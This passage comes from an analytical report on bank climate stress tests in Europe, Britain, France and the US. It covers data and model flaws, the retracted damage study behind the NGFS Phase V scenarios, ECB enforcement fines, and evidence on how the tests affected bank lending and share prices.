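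In the euro-area test, banks projected the sharpest cuts in lending to high-emitting sectors under the scenario with no new climate policy, partly because growth was lowest there. They projected half as much lending to electricity and energy companies as in the orderly scenario. For the seven most polluting sectors, these cuts made losses without new climate policy look smaller than losses in a late transition. A reader who didn't know about the lending assumption could easily draw the wrong conclusion about climate policy.

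Another problem arises when every bank plans to stop lending to the same sector, because a refinery that nobody will refinance is much more likely to default. The ACPR dealt with part of this by checking that the banks' combined lending plans would still finance the scenario's economy. The Bank of England held balance sheets fixed for the loss estimates and asked separately how firms would respond. It acknowledged that this probably raised the estimated losses, but it could then see the combined effect of the responses, including the risk that banks would stop financing fossil fuels faster than clean energy could replace them. The Bank of England's design seems better, since banks can't lower their estimated losses by promising to sell loans before the losses occur.

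### Missing data and models built for something else

To estimate how a flood would affect a loan, a bank has to know where the building is, and many banks didn't. Only two French institutions could estimate how a loss of insurance cover would affect their credit risk, mainly because the others could not locate their exposures precisely enough. American banks lacked consistent data on building materials, the number of floors and insurance deductibles. In the euro area, 65 percent of the banks had to use proxies for energy ratings when they reported on property loans, often based on the year of construction. Banks everywhere relied heavily on outside vendors for emissions estimates. The American banks said they had trouble checking the vendors' models, because the models were proprietary and there was little historical data to test them against.

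Most banks then fed the climate numbers into the credit models they already had. Those models assume that borrowers will default for the same reasons as in the past. The ECB compared the banks' projected default rates with the fall in each sector's output in the scenarios. It found that the default rates hardly differed between sectors, apart from mining. About a tenth of the 41 banks had not used climate factors.

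The French pilot revealed a problem with extending ordinary stress tests to 30 years. Ordinary European tests cover three years, and a loan that defaults stays on the books as defaulted. Over 30 years, the same rule makes bad loans pile up until the balance sheet is full of defaults that no real bank would still be carrying.

The clearest sign of trouble is how much banks disagreed about the same borrower. In the British exercise, the highest estimates of loss on a given corporate customer were on average about ten times the lowest. In the American one, the Federal Reserve looked at companies that borrowed from more than one of the six banks. For more than 20 percent of those loans, the banks' estimates of how much the transition would raise the default probability differed by over 1 percentage point, and for almost 6 percent by over 5 points. The borrower and the scenario were the same each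 time, so the difference came from the banks' methods and data. (Errors in the scenarios themselves are a separate matter.)

The supervisors all said that the exercises had taught the firms a lot, and there is some evidence for this. In 2021 about a quarter of the large euro-area banks had carried out a climate stress test of any kind. By the end of that year, with the ECB's test approaching, about 40 percent said they had a framework for running one. The ECB cautions that the two surveys asked different questions. It also found that only 19 percent of the banks with a framework used it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

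### The argument over capital

Each supervisor ruled out using the results to set capital. The ECB said the results would enter its annual review of each bank only in an "indirect and qualitative way". The French exercise had no regulatory purpose and was voluntary, although the banks that joined held 85 percent of the country's bank assets.

The Bank of England gave the fullest argument against using capital requirements to fight climate change. It thought higher requirements would probably cut emissions less effectively than direct climate policy, such as a carbon tax, and might make banks less safe. It left open the separate question of whether banks need more capital to withstand the effects of climate change.

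The timing of the losses makes even that second question difficult. Capital rules are usually based on losses over about the next year, and shareholders' money held today against a carbon price shock in 2040 would go unused for years. A bank can also cover losses of 10 or 15 percent of profits from its earnings.

People who want higher capital requirements reply that the supervisors' own caveats support them. The ECB said that its €70 billion figure was a serious underestimate, and capital is meant for losses that nobody can forecast well. Supervisors will not have good data on 3 °C of warming until it has happened. Finance Watch, a campaign group in Brussels, has proposed a risk weight of 1,250 percent on loans for new fossil fuel exploration and production. A €10 million loan would then count as €125 million of risk-weighted assets. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, the bank would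 need €10 million of capital, so its shareholders would have to fund the entire loan. Supervisors could apply this rule without a climate model, but it is very close to using capital rules as climate policy, which the Bank of England warned against.

The tenfold disagreement between banks is probably the strongest practical objection. Suppose two banks hold identical loans, and one projects a loss of £1 million while the other projects £10 million. If the projections determine how much capital each bank must hold, the second bank must hold more because it was careful, and next year it will look for a milder model. Unlike the American regulators in 2009, the climate supervisors had little to check the banks' answers against. In its climate exercise, the Federal Reserve did not independently verify the banks' figures or produce its own.

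The case for requiring extra capital against climate losses is reasonable in principle, but supervisors could not have used these tests to work out how much to require. A bank could also do the exercise badly and, at least at first, face few consequences.

### Fines for missing a deadline

A few months after publishing the stress test results, the ECB began using another way to put pressure on banks. In November 2022, it sent them letters with deadlines for managing their climate and environmental risks properly, according to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Spanish Bank ABANCA for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*. Banks that missed a deadline received a binding decision backed by periodic penalty payments, which build up daily until the bank complies, for up to six months. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq describes the sequence as an escalation from stated expectations, through reviews and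 stress tests, to enforcement.

The ECB (2025) imposed the first penalty on November 10, 2025, ordering the Spanish bank ABANCA to pay €187,650. On December 1, 2023, the ECB had required the bank to work out which climate and environmental risks were material to its business. ABANCA had until March 31, 2024 and was 65 days late, according to ESG Post's *ECB fines ABANCA for failure to assess climate and environmental risks*. The ECB later fined Crédit Agricole, a much larger French bank, about €7.6 million for missing a similar deadline, according to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Crédit Agricole €7.6 Million for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*.

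Both banks were penalized for being late with an assessment, not for having too many risky loans or losing too much in a scenario. A supervisor can enforce such a deadline without agreeing with the bank about carbon prices in 2040, because it only has to establish whether the bank did the work on time. The sums are small for banks of this size, and a bank can comply in full and still lend to the same borrowers. But the penalties give managers a reason to take the next request seriously, which the 2022 test alone did not.

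### The American withdrawal

The Federal Reserve had always been cautious about its pilot. It wrote in its report that it neither prohibits nor discourages lending to any class of customer, and that the results had no consequences for capital or supervision. It joined the NGFS in December 2020 and left on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, saying that the group's work had spread beyond the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators withdrew the climate risk principles they had issued two years earlier for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. They argued that existing rules already required banks to manage all their material risks.

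Work continued outside the United States. The ECB imposed its first climate-related penalty less than a month after US regulators withdrew their climate principles, and the NGFS published a guide for supervisors in September 2026.

One explanation for the difference is the law. EU legislation requires the ECB to run a stress test every year, and in 2022 it used the climate test to meet that obligation. Legislation also gives the ECB its power to impose daily penalties. In the United States, no statute required the Federal Reserve to test banks for climate risk. It relied on its general authority over the safety of banks, so it could stop without a vote in Congress whenever its leaders read that authority more narrowly.

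The comparison within the United States is more informative, because both tests faced the same political conditions. Congress made the yearly recession test a legal requirement in 2010, and the Federal Reserve still runs it. The climate exercise was discretionary and ended after a single round. This is only one country, and climate is a far more partisan subject there than bank capital, so the missing statute can't be the whole explanation. A statute doesn't protect a test's content either, as the recent changes to the American recession test show. But officials who want to abolish a test required by statute have to persuade a legislature, whereas the agencies that wrote the climate principles needed only to issue a notice to withdraw them.

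## How reliable were the climate scenarios?

A bank in a climate stress test can argue with its supervisor about its own loans, but it normally has to accept the scenario, so careful work by the bank won't fix an error in it. The best-documented error was in the damage function that the NGFS adopted in November 2024 for Phase V, the fifth edition of its scenarios.

The function came from "The economic commitment of climate change", a paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz that *Nature* had published that April. With it, the NGFS raised its estimates of losses from gradual warming two- to fourfold, depending on the scenario. The estimated loss in 2050 rose from 5 to 15 percent of world output under Current Policies and from 2 to 7 percent under Net Zero 2050. The gap between the two scenarios, roughly the climate damage that early action avoids by then, grew from about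 $8 trillion to $22 trillion a year. The old and new figures aren't quite comparable, because the NGFS had used pessimistic settings in earlier editions, suspecting that the old function understated losses. The estimates rose even though it switched to middle-of-the-range settings in Phase V.

### A data error in one small country

Kotz and his colleagues had estimated that climate change would lower world income 19 percent by mid-century and, with high emissions, about 62 percent by 2100. Those losses were roughly three times what earlier studies had found. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, one of *Nature*'s anonymous reviewers wrote, "I have a hard time in believing the results", but later approved the paper. Institutions including the World Bank and the US government used the work for financial planning.

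In August 2025, *Nature* published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang. They had rerun the analysis, leaving out a different country each time. For most countries, this hardly changed the projected losses, but leaving out Uzbekistan cut the loss from 62 to 23 percent in 2100 and from 19 to 6 percent in 2050.

In the paper's data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90 percent in 2000, and in 2010 it rose by more than 90 percent in some regions. World Bank figures for the past 40 years stay between a 0.2 percent fall and a 7.7 percent rise. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where the three authors worked, traced the problem to the data for 1995 to 1999. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the source data for those years had been wrongly converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that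 allow for local prices. The figures from 2000 onward came from a different source, so the series jumped where the two met.

One small country could matter so much in a worldwide dataset because this kind of statistical model fits the line that minimizes the squared errors, and squaring gives extreme values much more weight. A swing of 90 percent counts as much as 900 swings of 3 percent. If the weather in Uzbekistan was unusual around the time of the false collapse, the model will attribute much of the collapse to the weather.

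### Twenty regions in one economy

The other critique was about how certain the results were. Kotz and his colleagues had divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, which gave them roughly ten times as many observations as a study of whole countries. Their method treated each region as a separate piece of evidence. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, checked this using the residuals, the part of each region's growth that the model can't explain. Between regions of the same country, the residuals had an average correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean they always moved together. One would expect this, since a recession or a rise in interest rates hits a whole country at once.

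Under a standard formula, if n regions have a correlation of r with each other, their average contains about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent regions. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is 20 / 13.35, or about 1.5. The formula is exact only for a simple average, but it shows that the extra regions may have added little information.

When Schötz allowed for these correlations, average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect on growth. The damage from high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049 in the original paper, but remained indistinguishable until at least 2100 in the corrected version.

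Kotz and his colleagues accepted most of the criticism and published a revised analysis the same month. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that straddled two data sources, added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The central estimate for mid-century fell only slightly, from 18.8 to 17.4 percent, while the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. The yearly loss fell from $38 trillion to $32 trillion, which is about five times, rather than six times, the cost of limiting warming to 2 °C, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

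Hsiang objected to changing the method after the error came to light. It is hard to tell how much of the 17.4 percent depends on the new control. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignored strong correlations between distant places within the same economy. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance.

Both claims can be true. In Schötz's results, regions in different countries have a correlation of 0.17 when they are less than 1,000 km apart and about zero when they are farther apart. Within a country, distance makes almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.65 below 1,000 km and 0.66 above it. Schötz therefore seems to be right that a 500 km limit misses many of the correlations that matter in large countries such as the United States and China.

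The effect on the NGFS figures depends on which correction one accepts. If the 15 percent loss under Current Policies shrinks in the same proportion as the paper's estimate, it falls to about 14 percent with the paper's own revision and to about 5 percent, the Phase IV level, with Uzbekistan left out.

Pielke goes further in *Too Big to Fail*, arguing that the losses are not statistically different from zero at any point this century once the Uzbek data are corrected. But such a result may also be consistent with very large losses, which a risk manager has to care about. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports independent projections, made without the faulty data, of the same order of magnitude as the retracted ones. It also describes a critique by Hopper for the Bank Policy Institute, an American bank lobby group. Hopper argues that the model exaggerates damage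 by adding up a climate shock's effects over too many years. This matters because those lasting effects caused most of the increase between Phase IV and Phase V.

### What the retraction affected

*Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the oversight and says the authors will submit a new version for peer review.

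The retraction undermined only part of Phase V:

- It affected the losses from gradual warming, including the estimates for individual countries. It also affected every result from NiGEM, the NGFS's model of the world economy, that includes those losses, and the REMIND-MAgPIE runs in which climate damage feeds back into the energy system.
- It did not affect carbon prices, emissions or the economic effects of climate policy in the standard runs. The estimates for floods, cyclones, droughts and heatwaves came from Phase IV, and the short-term scenarios didn't use the paper.

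The loan to the cement company in the earlier example would therefore look the same, since its losses came entirely from the carbon price. The supervisors' tests of 2020 to 2024 were also unaffected, because they came before Phase V. The British and euro-area tests used Phase II, according to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*. The problem affected the banks that had used Phase V to estimate physical risk in their own planning.

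The NGFS had first responded in August 2025, telling users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This was the authors' own view, and no peer reviewer had yet checked it. The NGFS left it out of its November notice. On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) asked users to take the retraction into account when applying the Phase V results, and promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026. It also announced an independent scientific advisory committee.

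The committee is a sensible response, since Kotz and Wenz had also worked on the Phase V scenarios. PIK is still involved in the next edition, as its *NGFS VI* project page shows, and excluding it would remove one of the three energy models. The speed of adoption was probably a bigger problem than the overlap in staff. The NGFS tries to use the latest science, and it published Phase V less than seven months after the paper came out. The critiques appeared nine months after that. The committee could help most by making the NGFS wait to use a result in official scenarios until other researchers have tried to reproduce it.

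### The complaint that the scenarios were too mild

Some economists thought the Phase V losses were too high, but many climate scientists and actuaries thought the NGFS's loss estimates had always been far too low. The best-known statement of this view is *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, a 2023 report from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and the University of Exeter. It argued that the climate models used in finance gave implausibly mild results for a very hot world because they left out tipping points, sea-level rise and mass migration. The actuary Sandy Trust, in a 2025 report quoted in Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, compared the NGFS's approach to assessing the risk of the Titanic hitting an iceberg while ignoring the possibility of it sinking.

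The NGFS acknowledges most of these omissions. Its own list includes tipping points, sea-level rise, migration, damage to nature and "polycrises", meaning several crises that make each other worse. The scenarios also leave out conflict, except to the extent that the historical data include output lost to wars that weather caused.

On tipping points, the NGFS replies that their effects often take centuries and are very uncertain, while the scenarios stop in 2100. This is a fair answer for the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, but less so for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. Carbon Tracker cites research suggesting that this circulation could tip within 50 years and cut the potential wheat and corn harvest by about two-thirds. The NGFS says that the climate models behind its physical risk indicators do simulate the circulation,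 but simulating it doesn't provide an estimate of how its collapse would affect food supplies and banks.

The estimates for individual hazards have gaps too. According to Ju and colleagues, the cyclone estimates cover wind damage to buildings and other assets but not damage from heavy rain. The flood estimates cover only rivers. The economic model handles these disasters country by country, with fixed assumptions about world trade and how governments react. If droughts ruined the harvest in three large grain exporters in the same year, the model could include the lost crops in each country, but it wouldn't show the exporters banning grain sales, importers bidding up the price of what remains, or a resulting food riot bringing down a government that owes money to foreign banks. The short-term scenarios of 2025, which include closely spaced disasters, partly address this.

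### Why a fitted curve stays low

Much of the mildness comes from fitting a curve to the weather of recent decades and extending it to temperatures that nobody has experienced. Even a very good fit to past weather is little evidence that the curve is accurate at 3 °C of warming.

To see why, we can add a second term to the earlier function, in which the loss is 1.25 times the square of the warming. The new term, which stands for tipping points and social breakdown, is tiny at low temperatures and grows very fast as they rise. The numbers are invented.

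| Warming | Loss with 1.25 × T² | Loss with 1.25 × T² + 0.05 × T⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 °C | 1.25% | 1.3% |
| 2 °C | 5% | 8.2% |
| 3 °C | 11.25% | 47.7% |

At 1 °C the two curves differ by a twentieth of a percent of output, far less than the ordinary ups and downs of an economy. No statistician could tell from data up to that point which curve was right. At 3 °C, one describes a bad recession that never ends and the other the loss of almost half the world's income. (The second curve passes 100 percent before 4 °C, so a real version would need a ceiling. Some critics prefer a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has one built in.)

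Carbon Tracker says that the NGFS uses a function based on the square of temperature. That describes the Phase V function poorly, because it has several weather variables and effects lasting up to ten years. But the objection applies to any function fitted to past weather. If the data include no ice sheet collapse, they can't be used to estimate what one would cost, and leaving that cost out has the same effect on the result as assuming it is zero.

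Past weather is also a poor guide because the rest of the world was normal at the time, so a country with a failed harvest could import food from somewhere cooler or wetter. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) makes a similar point about older studies that compared hot and cold regions at a single moment, arguing that trade smooths out the differences between regions but could not do so in the same way if every region warmed. Estrada, Tol and Botzen (2023), in *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change*, find that models using only the global average temperature greatly underestimate losses, because some places warm much faster than others.

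Measuring losses as a share of output can also make a disaster look small. Farming makes up about 4 percent of the world economy, so a model that simply added up losses by sector would count losing two-thirds of farm output as a loss of less than 3 percent of world output, even though billions of people would have too little to eat.

Published estimates vary widely because so little constrains the curve. Carbon Tracker cites a review by Britain's fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, in which economic papers put the average loss at 4 °C of warming at 4.2 percent. Altiorem's summary of *Recalibrating climate risk* gives losses of 44 to 88 percent at 3 °C, based on functions informed by a survey of 68 climate scientists. Those scientists know much more than economists about physical thresholds but probably less about how people and firms would adapt, and neither group has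 observed an economy at 3 °C.

The two sides' complaints are compatible. Kotz and his colleagues may have overstated the harms that can be inferred from past weather, while the NGFS left out those that can't. The 15 percent figure could still be about right, but only if the two errors cancel out.

### Oil prices that rise in every scenario

Another criticism concerns transition risk, which the retraction did not affect. Mike Coffin, head of oil and gas at Carbon Tracker, was surprised that the oil price rises in all Phase V scenarios, including those where the world quickly stops using oil. Carbon Tracker would expect it to fall.

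In the NGFS's energy models, the oil price depends on long-run extraction costs and not on short-term market swings. The cost of extracting the most expensive barrel still needed sets the price. When demand falls, producers can close their most expensive wells, so the price should drop. But the cheapest fields also gradually run out, which pushes the price up. For the price to rise in Net Zero 2050, this depletion, or some other constraint in the models, has to outweigh a steep fall in demand, which seems unlikely.

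The price path can determine whether a bank's loan looks safe. Suppose an oil producer pumps a million barrels a year at a cost of $45 each and owes $20 million a year in interest. It earns $35 million at $80 a barrel, which covers the interest, but only $5 million at $50, so it defaults. A bank that used the higher price would conclude that its loan was safe even as the world gave up oil. Carbon Tracker has long campaigned on the idea that fossil fuel investments will lose their value, so it has a stake in this argument. But the NGFS could easily test its objection by publishing a variant with falling prices.

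### One set of scenarios for everyone

An error in the NGFS scenarios can affect a large part of the world's financial system, whereas an error in one bank's model does limited harm. The NGFS had 152 members in January 2026, according to its *From Principles to Practice* (2026), and supervisors in Europe, Canada, Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan have used its scenarios in their tests. A modeler at IIASA, the Austrian institute that runs one of the energy models, says that central banks oblige commercial banks to use the scenarios.

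Suppose ten banks each estimate the flood losses on coastal mortgages, and the true figure is 10 percent. If they work independently, some will say 5 percent and others 15. The banks with high estimates will lend less on the coast, and the supervisor will notice the disagreement and ask about it. If all ten take a figure of 2 percent from the same official scenario, they will all lend too much, and their agreement will seem to confirm the figure. When the floods come, they will all try to sell coastal houses at the same time. The tenfold disagreement between banks in the British climate test was embarrassing but visible, whereas comparing the banks' estimates would not have revealed a mistake in the scenario they shared.

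There is still a good case for sharing scenarios, because supervisors can't compare banks that have each imagined a different future, and most banks could not build a climate model. Public scenarios also get more scrutiny. Bearpark and his colleagues could find the Uzbek error because the data were open, whereas a similar error in a vendor's private model might have gone unnoticed for years. A better solution is probably to keep the common policy stories and attach several damage functions to each. The NGFS already uses three energy models, but Phase V had only one damage function, even though the damage was the most uncertain part. In November 2025, the NGFS took a step in this direction by adding a variant of Current Policies in which the climate responds more strongly to emissions.

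### "Not forecasts"

The NGFS generally replies to critics that its scenarios illustrate plausible futures and are not forecasts. Jean Boissinot of the Banque de France was more modest when he discussed the fourth edition. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that he told users nobody claimed to know definitively how to model the economic effects of extreme weather.

This is a good defense of the policy assumptions, since nobody should blame the NGFS if governments don't follow the Net Zero 2050 path. It is a weaker defense of the damage function. An estimate that output will be 15 percent lower if the world warms by 2 °C can be wrong, even though it doesn't predict that the world will warm that much.

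The NGFS also says that banks using its scenarios must still design their own risk management, and that users should consider tail risks the scenarios may leave out. If they did, they would be less likely to all miss the same risks. But banks that had trouble finding basic data for the supervisors' tests were unlikely to add their own estimate of an ocean current's collapse. A supervisor that requires banks to use a scenario also bears some responsibility for its contents.

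### Which faults would recur elsewhere

The currency conversion, the 500 km limit and the oil prices are problems of climate economics. Researchers can fix them with better data, better statistics and other models. It took only a few people with access to the files to discover the currency conversion problem. Even the disagreement over how long a climate shock lasts may narrow as more years of data come in.

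The two curves show a problem that would affect any official scenario of an unprecedented event, such as a pandemic far deadlier than any on record or an AI catastrophe. For an AI catastrophe, there isn't even an equivalent of the weather data. Modelers of such events have to extend what they know into conditions nobody has observed, and several very different extensions fit the evidence equally well. They tend to leave harms they can't quantify out of the total. They also can't correct the model by waiting to see what happens, as bank regulators can after a recession, because by then the scenario is no longer useful.

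Regulators can still publish a range, include the unquantified harms as explicit assumptions, and ask firms to work backward from failure, as the ECB did for geopolitical risk. But whether firms should prepare for a loss of 11 percent or 48 percent depends on how much caution the public wants. Officials should make that judgment openly instead of leaving it to the modelers' choice of curve.

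## Did climate stress tests change bank lending?

Banks had no capital at stake in the climate tests, and the scenarios left out much of the danger. Preparing for the tests could still have led banks to charge polluting companies more or lend them less. Economists have looked for both effects in loan records, company accounts and share prices. Most of the effects they found are small or appear at only some of the banks, and one study found that tested banks lent more to polluters.

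The studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in lending at tested banks with the change at untested banks over the same period. Looking only at tested banks before and after a test would be misleading, because the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the jump in energy prices also changed lending. Suppose tested banks charged heavy polluters 0.20 percentage points more than clean companies before a test and 0.35 points more afterward, while at untested banks the gap went from 0.20 to 0.30. The gap grew by 0.15 points at tested banks and 0.10 at untested banks, so the estimated effect of the test is 0.05 points. This estimate assumes that without the test the gap would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before the test, but they cannot observe what the tested banks would have done afterward without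 it.

Under euro area law, the ECB directly supervises the "significant" banks, most of which have more than €30 billion of assets. Only these banks took its 2022 climate stress test, so the smaller banks, which national authorities supervise, can serve as a comparison group. Large banks differ from small ones in many ways, although which banks count as significant depends partly on how they happen to be organized. Savings banks in Germany, for example, are small and separate, while those in France belong to one large group, BPCE.

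Four studies measure the effect on lending. Two examine the ECB's test: *Stress Testing European Banks' Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026) and *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco, 2025). *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2025) combines the British, French and European tests. *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies the French pilot.

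| Study | Banks compared | Data | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Bandt and colleagues | Significant euro-area banks and smaller, untested ones | 2.2 million new loans, within two years of October 2021 | No clear change in how interest rates vary with carbon intensity |
| Gschossmann and colleagues | Participants in the ECB test and nonparticipants | Individual euro-area loans | Less credit to emission-intensive industries |
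| Bischof and colleagues | 55 tested and 175 untested banks | Bank reports and the accounts of 66,000 borrowers, 2017–2022 | More disclosure, no change in borrowing |
| Fuchs and colleagues | Nine French banking groups and other lenders | Syndicated loans, which several banks make together | More credit to high emitters, at higher rates |

### What ten basis points buys

De Bandt and colleagues measured how steeply the spread on new loans (the interest rate above a benchmark) rose with the borrower's carbon intensity (its greenhouse gas emissions per euro of sales). They set the start of the test at October 2021, when the ECB sent banks the detailed methodology. Before then, untested banks charged about 7 basis points more for each 2.7-fold increase in carbon intensity. The estimated effect of the test on this premium at the tested banks was less than half a basis point, but the standard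 error was 3 basis points, so the test could also have nearly doubled the premium or removed most of it.

The researchers found that the average reflects two changes that cancel out. Among their existing clients, tested banks moved new credit away from the more carbon-intensive companies. They also tied loan prices more closely to carbon intensity for companies that had just become clients or were about to leave. A new borrower pays about 10 basis points more for each standard deviation of extra carbon intensity. For companies that kept borrowing from the same bank, the price hardly responded.

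On a €10 million loan, 10 basis points is €10,000 a year. The average spread in the sample is 2.95 percentage points, or €295,000 a year on the same loan, so the premium adds about 3 percent to what the borrower pays above the benchmark. That premium is for a difference of one standard deviation, which means roughly eight times the emissions per euro of sales. However, multiplying the coefficient in the researchers' breakdown by the standard deviation they report gives about 20 basis points rather than 10, which would be €20,000 a year. An earlier survey by de Bandt and others covered ten papers on how banks respond to transition risk in general, and most of those put the increase at 25 to 50 basis points.

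A premium of ten basis points may be about enough to protect a bank. The lender to the imaginary cement company needed 12 basis points to cover its extra expected loss if it gave the Net Zero 2050 scenario a 10 percent chance. But on that company's $50 million loan, 10 basis points is $50,000 a year, or 10 cents for each of the 500,000 tons of carbon dioxide it emits. If the company owed a total of $500 million and every lender added the same premium, it would pay $1 a ton. The carbon price in Net Zero 2050 is already $98 a ton in 2025. A bank can therefore price its own risk quite accurately while the borrower pays for almost none of the damage its emissions cause.

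Even the 10 basis points are uncertain, partly because most small companies don't report their emissions and the researchers had to estimate them. They took each industry's national emissions, divided them among size classes according to sales, calculated an average per company, and divided that by the borrower's own sales. A cement works with carbon capture therefore gets the same figure as one without it that has the same sales in the same country. Errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller than it is.

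The shift among existing clients is even less certain. The researchers inferred it from how prices differed across clients and did not measure the amounts lent. When they counted the French pilot as a separate, earlier test, the estimated shift fell to about zero and the estimated effect on new borrowers shrank.

### Less credit for some polluters, more for others

Gschossmann and colleagues did look at the amount of credit. Banks that took the ECB test cut their lending to emission-intensive industries compared with banks that didn't, although the test had no capital consequences and the ECB published no bank's results. The cuts affected smaller borrowers more. Only the banks that did best in the test made significant cuts, which the researchers take as evidence that banks with better climate risk management act on what they know. But these banks may have already decided to move away from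 polluting industries, and built good climate models for the same reason. Because a bank's score isn't random, comparing good and bad performers gives weaker evidence than comparing tested and untested banks.

Bischof and colleagues found a similar division. They read the reports of 230 listed banks and counted how many of 35 climate disclosures each one made. The average tested bank added about 12, twice as many as the average untested bank. But about half of the tested banks added no more than the untested ones. The half that responded tended to have a record of climate commitments, investors and analysts who asked about the subject, or more climate risk to begin with.

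Bischof and colleagues found no overall difference between the borrowers of tested and untested banks. But among borrowers from banks that had greatly expanded their disclosure, the third with the highest transition risk ended up with less long-term debt and less total debt, and their sales and fixed assets grew more slowly. These banks shifted their lending as a whole toward shorter loans, which they can decline to renew before a high carbon price arrives.

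This study also has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't see loan contracts, so they inferred borrowing from company accounts and assumed that each company kept the same banks throughout. They also sorted the tested banks by how much their disclosure grew around the tests. That growth is itself a response to the tests, and a bank that had already decided to leave the coal industry might well have disclosed more and lent less even without them.

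In the French pilot, by contrast, Fuchs and colleagues found that participating banks increased lending to high emitters by 38 percent, at interest rates about 16 basis points higher, while other banks lent such companies less. In their account, the pilot made the banks better informed, and a bank that understands how a steelmaker will cope with a carbon price has less reason to avoid lending to it. Participating banks also discussed carbon emissions and climate scenarios more on investor calls, and were more likely to make loans for green purposes or with terms tied to environmental targets. Their high-emitting borrowers were more likely to adopt emission targets and used a larger share of renewable energy, but the borrowers' total emissions did not fall.

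The nine banking groups had volunteered for the pilot, and the researchers corrected for this statistically. They tested whether Covid, the war in Ukraine or the ECB's later test could explain the result, and concluded that none did. But nine groups is a small sample, and anything else that set large French banks apart in those years could have affected the outcome.

Differences in who was borrowing may explain why one study found more credit in France and another found less in the euro area as a whole. Syndicated loans go mostly to big companies, which can afford to publish a transition plan, answer a bank's questions and build a cleaner plant. A small foundry may not be able to do any of these, and most of the cuts that Gschossmann and colleagues found fell on small borrowers. Banks may have financed large polluters through the transition and dropped small ones. The studies also measured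 pollution differently. The French study used a company's total emissions, which are high for any big manufacturer, even an efficient one.

There is some evidence against that explanation. Aiello (2024), as summarized by de Bandt and colleagues, found that the ECB's climate supervision moved credit toward companies with low emissions, but that high emitters' promises to cut emissions made little difference to banks. If banks give little weight to such plans, it is harder to see why better information would make them lend more to polluters.

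Banks also had a commercial reason not to cut lending to high emitters by much. In its 2022 test, the ECB found that almost two-thirds of banks' income from corporate customers came from industries with high greenhouse gas emissions.

### Borrowers who found another lender

If a tested bank refuses to lend to a refinery and an untested bank lends it the money instead, the tested bank is safer but emissions are the same. This substitution also biases difference-in-differences estimates. Suppose tested banks cut their lending to polluters from €100 million to €90 million and untested banks raise theirs from €100 million to €110 million. The estimated effect would be a €20 million reduction at tested banks relative to untested ones, although polluters are borrowing as much as before. The cut that Gschossmann and colleagues measured relative to nonparticipants may therefore overstate how much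 credit borrowers lost. The method could also understate the effect if small untested banks heard the ECB's speeches and copied the large banks, because the two groups would then look more alike.

Bischof and colleagues found signs that other banks replaced some of the long-term lending that the more committed banks cut. Borrowers from untested banks, if anything, took on more long-term debt after the tests, and tested banks that hadn't expanded their disclosure moved toward longer loans while the more committed banks moved toward shorter ones. The replacement can't have been complete, because the committed banks' riskiest clients grew more slowly.

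The American test of 2009 had a similar effect. According to Connolly (2021), which de Bandt and colleagues also describe, the tested banks reduced their syndicated lending, and European banks and untested American ones took over much of it. Most companies could still borrow, but those that depended heavily on banks with poor results could not.

Lending can shift to other banks even when supervisors impose real capital charges. Brazil requires banks to hold capital against environmental risks, and Miguel, Pedraza and Ruiz-Ortega (2024) found that large banks there cut credit to the exposed sectors while smaller banks replaced part of it. The sectors' output and emissions did not change significantly. A test that covers only the biggest lenders probably has the most effect on borrowers who can't get credit elsewhere, and these tend to be small companies rather than the biggest polluters.

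### How bank shares reacted

Shareholders could pressure a bank even where the supervisor doesn't, by selling its shares if it looks vulnerable. Researchers test for this with event studies, in which they estimate how a bank's shares normally move with the market, then check whether the shares did better or worse than that in the days around an announcement.

Findings on the effects of the ECB's tests conflict. *Climate Stress Test* (Torricelli, Pederzoli and Ferrari, 2023) examines the share prices of 33 banks around an earlier, top-down ECB exercise that covered about 1,600 banking groups and four million companies. The shares didn't react when the ECB described the method in March 2021. When it published the results that September, the shares beat their normal return by 2.2 percent from three days before to three days after, and by 4.6 percent from ten days before to ten days after. The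 researchers think investors had expected worse results.

In *Spotlight on physical risk*, Fiordelisi, Ricci and Santilli (2024) found that bank shares fell both when the ECB launched the 2022 test, on October 18, 2021, and when it published the results the following July. The launch came less than four weeks after the results that had pleased investors. Banks with branches in places prone to floods, landslides or extreme heat did worst. The gap in returns between the least and the most exposed bank was 4.5 to 6.5 percent over the days around each event. Banks that had signed the Principles for Responsible Banking, a voluntary pledge, had some protection at the launch, but exposed banks that had signed did worse than those that hadn't when the results came out.

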